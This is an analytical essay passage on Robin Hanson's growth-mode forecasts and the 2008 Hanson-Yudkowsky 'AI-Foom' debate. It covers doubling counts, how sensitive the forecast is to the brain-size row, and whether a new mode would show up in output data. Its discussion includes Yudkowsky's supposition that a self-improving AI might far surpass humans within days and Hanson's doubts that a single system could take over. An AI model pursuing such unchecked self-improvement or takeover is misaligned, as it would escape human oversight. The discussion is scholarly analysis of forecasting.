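D = (1/a) × log₂(1 + 2^(a × g × (t − 2020)))

where a is the CES power of 0.094 and g is 0.158, the extra doublings a year that industry gains on farming (1/6.3 − 1/909). The formula gives about 9.1 doublings for the year 2000, close to the 9.2 in his table.

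Industry had doubled as many times as farming (7.6) by 1976 and as many times as hunting (8.9) by 1996. Both dates had passed when Hanson published, and no faster mode had begun. If industry also lasts as long as the brain mode's 16 doublings, the next mode would begin in 2072 by his calculation, or 2079 with the rounded figures used here. Without the brain row, his preferred model and his main way of counting would have produced only dates that had already proved wrong.

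He repeated the exercise with his narrower count, of doublings while a mode dominates the economy, and with the sum of exponentials. (The dates for the sum of exponentials do not follow exactly from the rounded entries in his table.)

| Way of counting | Dates from human modes | Date from the brain mode |
|---|---|---|
| CES model, doublings added to world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES model, doublings while the mode dominates | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |
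| Sum of four exponentials | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |

The brain mode always gives the latest date, by 45 to 96 years. The forecast therefore depends most on the brain row, which is also the weakest comparison because doublings of brain size and doublings of world product have no common scale. The next table applies the same formula to other measures of animals, using Hanson's growth rates except in the last row, which uses Moravec's 15-million-year doubling time for the largest nervous system.

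| What doubles | Doublings | Implied date of the next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Body length | 2.6 | 1856 |
| Body mass | 7.9 | 1981 |
| Encephalization | 11 | 2025 |
| Brain mass | 16 | 2079 |
| Nervous system, at Moravec's rate | 33 | 2217 |

These dates span 361 years, even though the first four rows describe the same animals with the same two growth rates. A forecaster who wanted a particular date could choose a measure to support it.

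The prediction interval for the number of doublings has the same problem. The two completed human modes give an 80 per cent range of 4.8 to 11.7 doublings for industry, and adding the brain mode widens that range to between 1 and 21. In the CES model, industry would reach the upper ends of these ranges in about 2033 and 2122 respectively. Including the brain mode therefore makes the speed of the next mode look more certain but its date far less certain.

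The two CES counts also rely on growth accelerating as the model predicts. For the count of doublings while a mode dominates, Hanson starts industry in 2020 and has it double every 6.3 years. If it doubled every 15 years from the same starting date, the human modes would give dates of 2134 and 2153, and the brain mode would give 2260. He knew the dates were the weaker part of the forecast. When he refit the model to data ending in 1900, industry's doubling time barely changed, but its crossover moved from 2020 to about 2060.

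### Yudkowsky's case against extrapolation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the risks of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed the whole method with Hanson in a series of blog posts in 2008. The institute later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else.

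When Hanson listed animal brains, humans, farming and industry as the past transitions, Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong list, because "farming" sets "too low a standard". He had also discounted animal brains five months earlier, writing that they were not major players until recently. What a cat learns disappears when it dies, so cat brains add little to the world over time. Natural selection did the designing, including the design of brains. The two transitions he takes seriously are the first self-copying molecules, which began natural selection, and human intelligence, which could design things much faster.

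He later softened his view of farming. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he called it a watershed invention for reasons other than the hundredfold population growth it brought. Settled farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debt, and those records led to writing. Food surpluses also let some people spend their lives on one subject, which he thinks adds more to human thought than having more farmers think about it now and then.

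These judgements rest on the claim that farmers, engineers and chip designers all had roughly the same brain as the hunters before them. They improved tools and knowledge, but they could not improve their own brains. An AI that could rewrite its own program would remove that limit, so we may not be able to predict what happens next from growth curves recorded under it. Yudkowsky worried about extending any trend past a change in whatever produces it, and he gave Moore's law as an example. If chips improve at a steady rate because human engineers work at a steady speed, there is no reason to expect that rate to continue once the engineers are programs running a million times faster.

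He therefore distinguished three kinds of forecasting problem. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket because they understand every part. For a software project or a shopping trip, people forecast better by asking how long similar ones took, which psychologists call taking the outside view. He thought neither method works for something new in kind, where the best one can do is reason loosely about causes. Such reasoning supports conclusions like "growth should speed up" but not a doubling time.

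His sharpest example compares two possible inventions. He guessed that a series of drugs that each raised intelligence by five IQ points might cut the world economy's doubling time to about seven years, because the drugs would leave the human brain mostly unchanged. An AI capable of redesigning itself might make the economy double much more often than once a month. He found it absurd to predict the same doubling time, about a month, regardless of which invention came first.

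*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) connected the argument to a problem in economics. Economists had observed that unemployment fell when inflation rose, and some concluded that governments could reduce unemployment by raising inflation. When the Federal Reserve tried this in the 1970s, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the old relation shifted. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that forecasters need to model the behaviour behind such a relation, because the relation may break down when policy changes. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to growth curves, which he expected to shift when minds change in speed, size and design.

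In the paper, Yudkowsky also disputes the sampling assumption. He argues that different processes produce different growth curves, and that the next curve is not a random draw from past ones. Hanson's calculation treats each speed-up factor as a random draw. Yudkowsky adds that people who take the outside view keep choosing different comparisons. Hanson compares the arrival of AI with farming and industry, and Kurzweil compares it with the history of Moore's law. One participant in an online discussion compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky saw no way to settle which comparison is right. He also thought a range of a month to a year for the next doubling time was too precise.

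If what matters is whether minds themselves are improving, the brain row is the only part of Hanson's table that shows this throughout. The change from animals to humans would then be the best guide to AI, and farming and industry would be poor ones. But that change also has the fewest reliable figures, and it has no common unit because growth is measured in brain size before it and in population after it.

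Yudkowsky draws on the hominid record without using doubling times. He points out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He takes this as evidence that each improvement in thinking did not require vastly more effort than the last, so a self-improving AI might not stall. He admits that this is a great simplification. The argument also uses time as a measure of how much selection occurred, but Du and colleagues suspect that selection on hominid brain size came in bursts.

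### Hanson's replies

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how thoroughly a new theory should be tested before anyone relies on it. Hanson argued that economists had tested their ideas about growth over decades on many kinds of case, while Yudkowsky had not tested the ideas he invented. He thought that because new concepts are easy to make up, people should first show that these concepts work where data are plentiful.

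He answered the example of drugs and AI by saying that his estimate was unconditional. He said it was the growth rate to expect without knowing which invention came next, and he did not claim that every invention would lead to the same rate. That is consistent, but an estimate that covers every possible cause must have a range wide enough to include all of their effects. If Yudkowsky's guesses are even roughly right, a range of 7 to 23 days is too narrow, because it excludes the seven-year doubling time.

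Hanson also rejected the distinction between deep causes and surface resemblance. Which feature matters depends on the question. A hammer's size matters when fitting it in a toolbox, and its conductivity matters when holding it up in a thunderstorm, but neither is deeper than the other. He thought sudden increases in growth were the useful feature here.

He then tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the past. If changes in how design happens matter most, the largest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science, and the smallest with everything else. Hanson found little sign of this. He looked at a standard list of five dramatic events in the early fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two belonged to the middle group, and none to the most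 important one. He added that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar amounts, whereas Yudkowsky's theory implied that the arrival of humans should have raised them much more than the other two.

This last point depends on the brain row, which gives the only figure for how much humans accelerated growth, the 152-fold step from brains to hunters. With a different measure of animals, the step could be 938-fold or 67-fold. Hanson's evidence that the human transition was no larger than the others therefore depends on measuring animals by brain mass, and it is weak evidence against Yudkowsky.

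Yudkowsky answered that growth in numbers is a poor measure of progress in design. He imagined a new kind of wolf that hunts 20 per cent better but needs 10 per cent more energy. It would replace the old kind, and if the supply of prey were fixed, the total number of wolves would fall. The example applies well to the hunter row, since a population can stay level while hominids become far more capable. But the argument also makes his own theory hard to test. Hanson asked why, if past changes in the way design happens had left no trace in the record, anyone should expect a future one to speed up growth.

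Hanson himself distinguishes between the transitions when he discusses who gains from them. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, and early humans displaced other species. Farming and industry spread more widely because other groups could copy the new methods or trade with the people who had them. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he said he expected copying and trade to continue with AI, which is one reason he doubted that a single system could take over. He did not rule out a huge rise in growth in the near future. But if the pre-human transitions are a poor guide to who will gain from the next mode because conditions have changed, they may be a poor guide to its speed for the same reason.

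*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later critique, makes a narrower objection to the outside view. It accepts that people who plan projects are usually too optimistic and should correct for it, but argues that this shows only that correcting for a known bias helps, not that extrapolation can predict the future in general. That seems right about the psychological evidence, which comes from tasks that people repeat many times, whereas Hanson has at most three past steps to work from.

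Hanson was less certain than his figures suggest. When asked, he put the chance that the sequence would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. An 80 per cent interval that assumes the sequence continues therefore has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of containing the outcome, plus any chance that the sequence fails and the outcome falls in the range anyway.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about precision. In Hanson's own estimates, using an observed doubling time for industry instead of a projected one, or adding one more biological mode, turns a range of days into a range of years. But Yudkowsky's reasoning gives only a direction, and he concedes that models with many hidden quantities are hard to fit to limited data. Someone who needs a number still has little to start from besides the historical steps, and the two steps from human history give almost the same central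 estimate as all three.

### Whether a new mode is visible in output

No new mode has appeared in world output. IEEE Spectrum's article reports that growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 and that no single technology affected it much. World output took about 19 years to double after 2000, and since the recovery from the pandemic it has grown roughly 3 per cent a year, which would double it in about 23 years. The CES model implies growth of nearly 6 per cent a year for 2026. The economy has been falling behind the model's forecast for the industrial mode alone.

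A new mode could be close without showing up in these figures. Hanson worked through an example in which it first has a noticeable effect in 2041 and eventually doubles the economy every 2.3 weeks. In that first year, the growth rate is only 6 per cent higher than usual, for instance 5.0 per cent instead of 4.7. The year before, the effect is less than a tenth as large. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years to 2040.

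The length of the warning depends on how abrupt the change is. If it were as gradual as the industrial revolution in the CES model, it would take about 68 of the new mode's doubling times, or three years at 2.3 weeks each. If it were as sharp as the change to farming, it would take 2.7 doubling times, or about six weeks, and could be over before statisticians published a quarterly estimate. Ordinary growth this year is therefore good evidence that such a change is not already far advanced, though it is only weak evidence about the years ahead.

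On Yudkowsky's account, there might be no warning in output. He wrote that an AI could spend months or years improving itself before it far surpassed humans, but that it might also take only days or seconds.

Hanson suggested that small sectors are a better place than total output to look for a new growth mode. If a new mode starts as a small sector inside the old economy, that sector should already be growing at about the new rate. He noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. The economy later reached the same 15-year doubling time. Someone looking for the next mode could likewise search for a small activity that has grown very fast for decades.

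Fast growth in one industry is not enough, because Hanson notes that such industries nearly always slow down as they run up against the size of the whole economy. His own candidate was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades. If the whole economy grew that fast, its doubling time would fall from 15 years by a factor of 8 to 15. That would be an enormous change, but far smaller than any of the three steps in his table.
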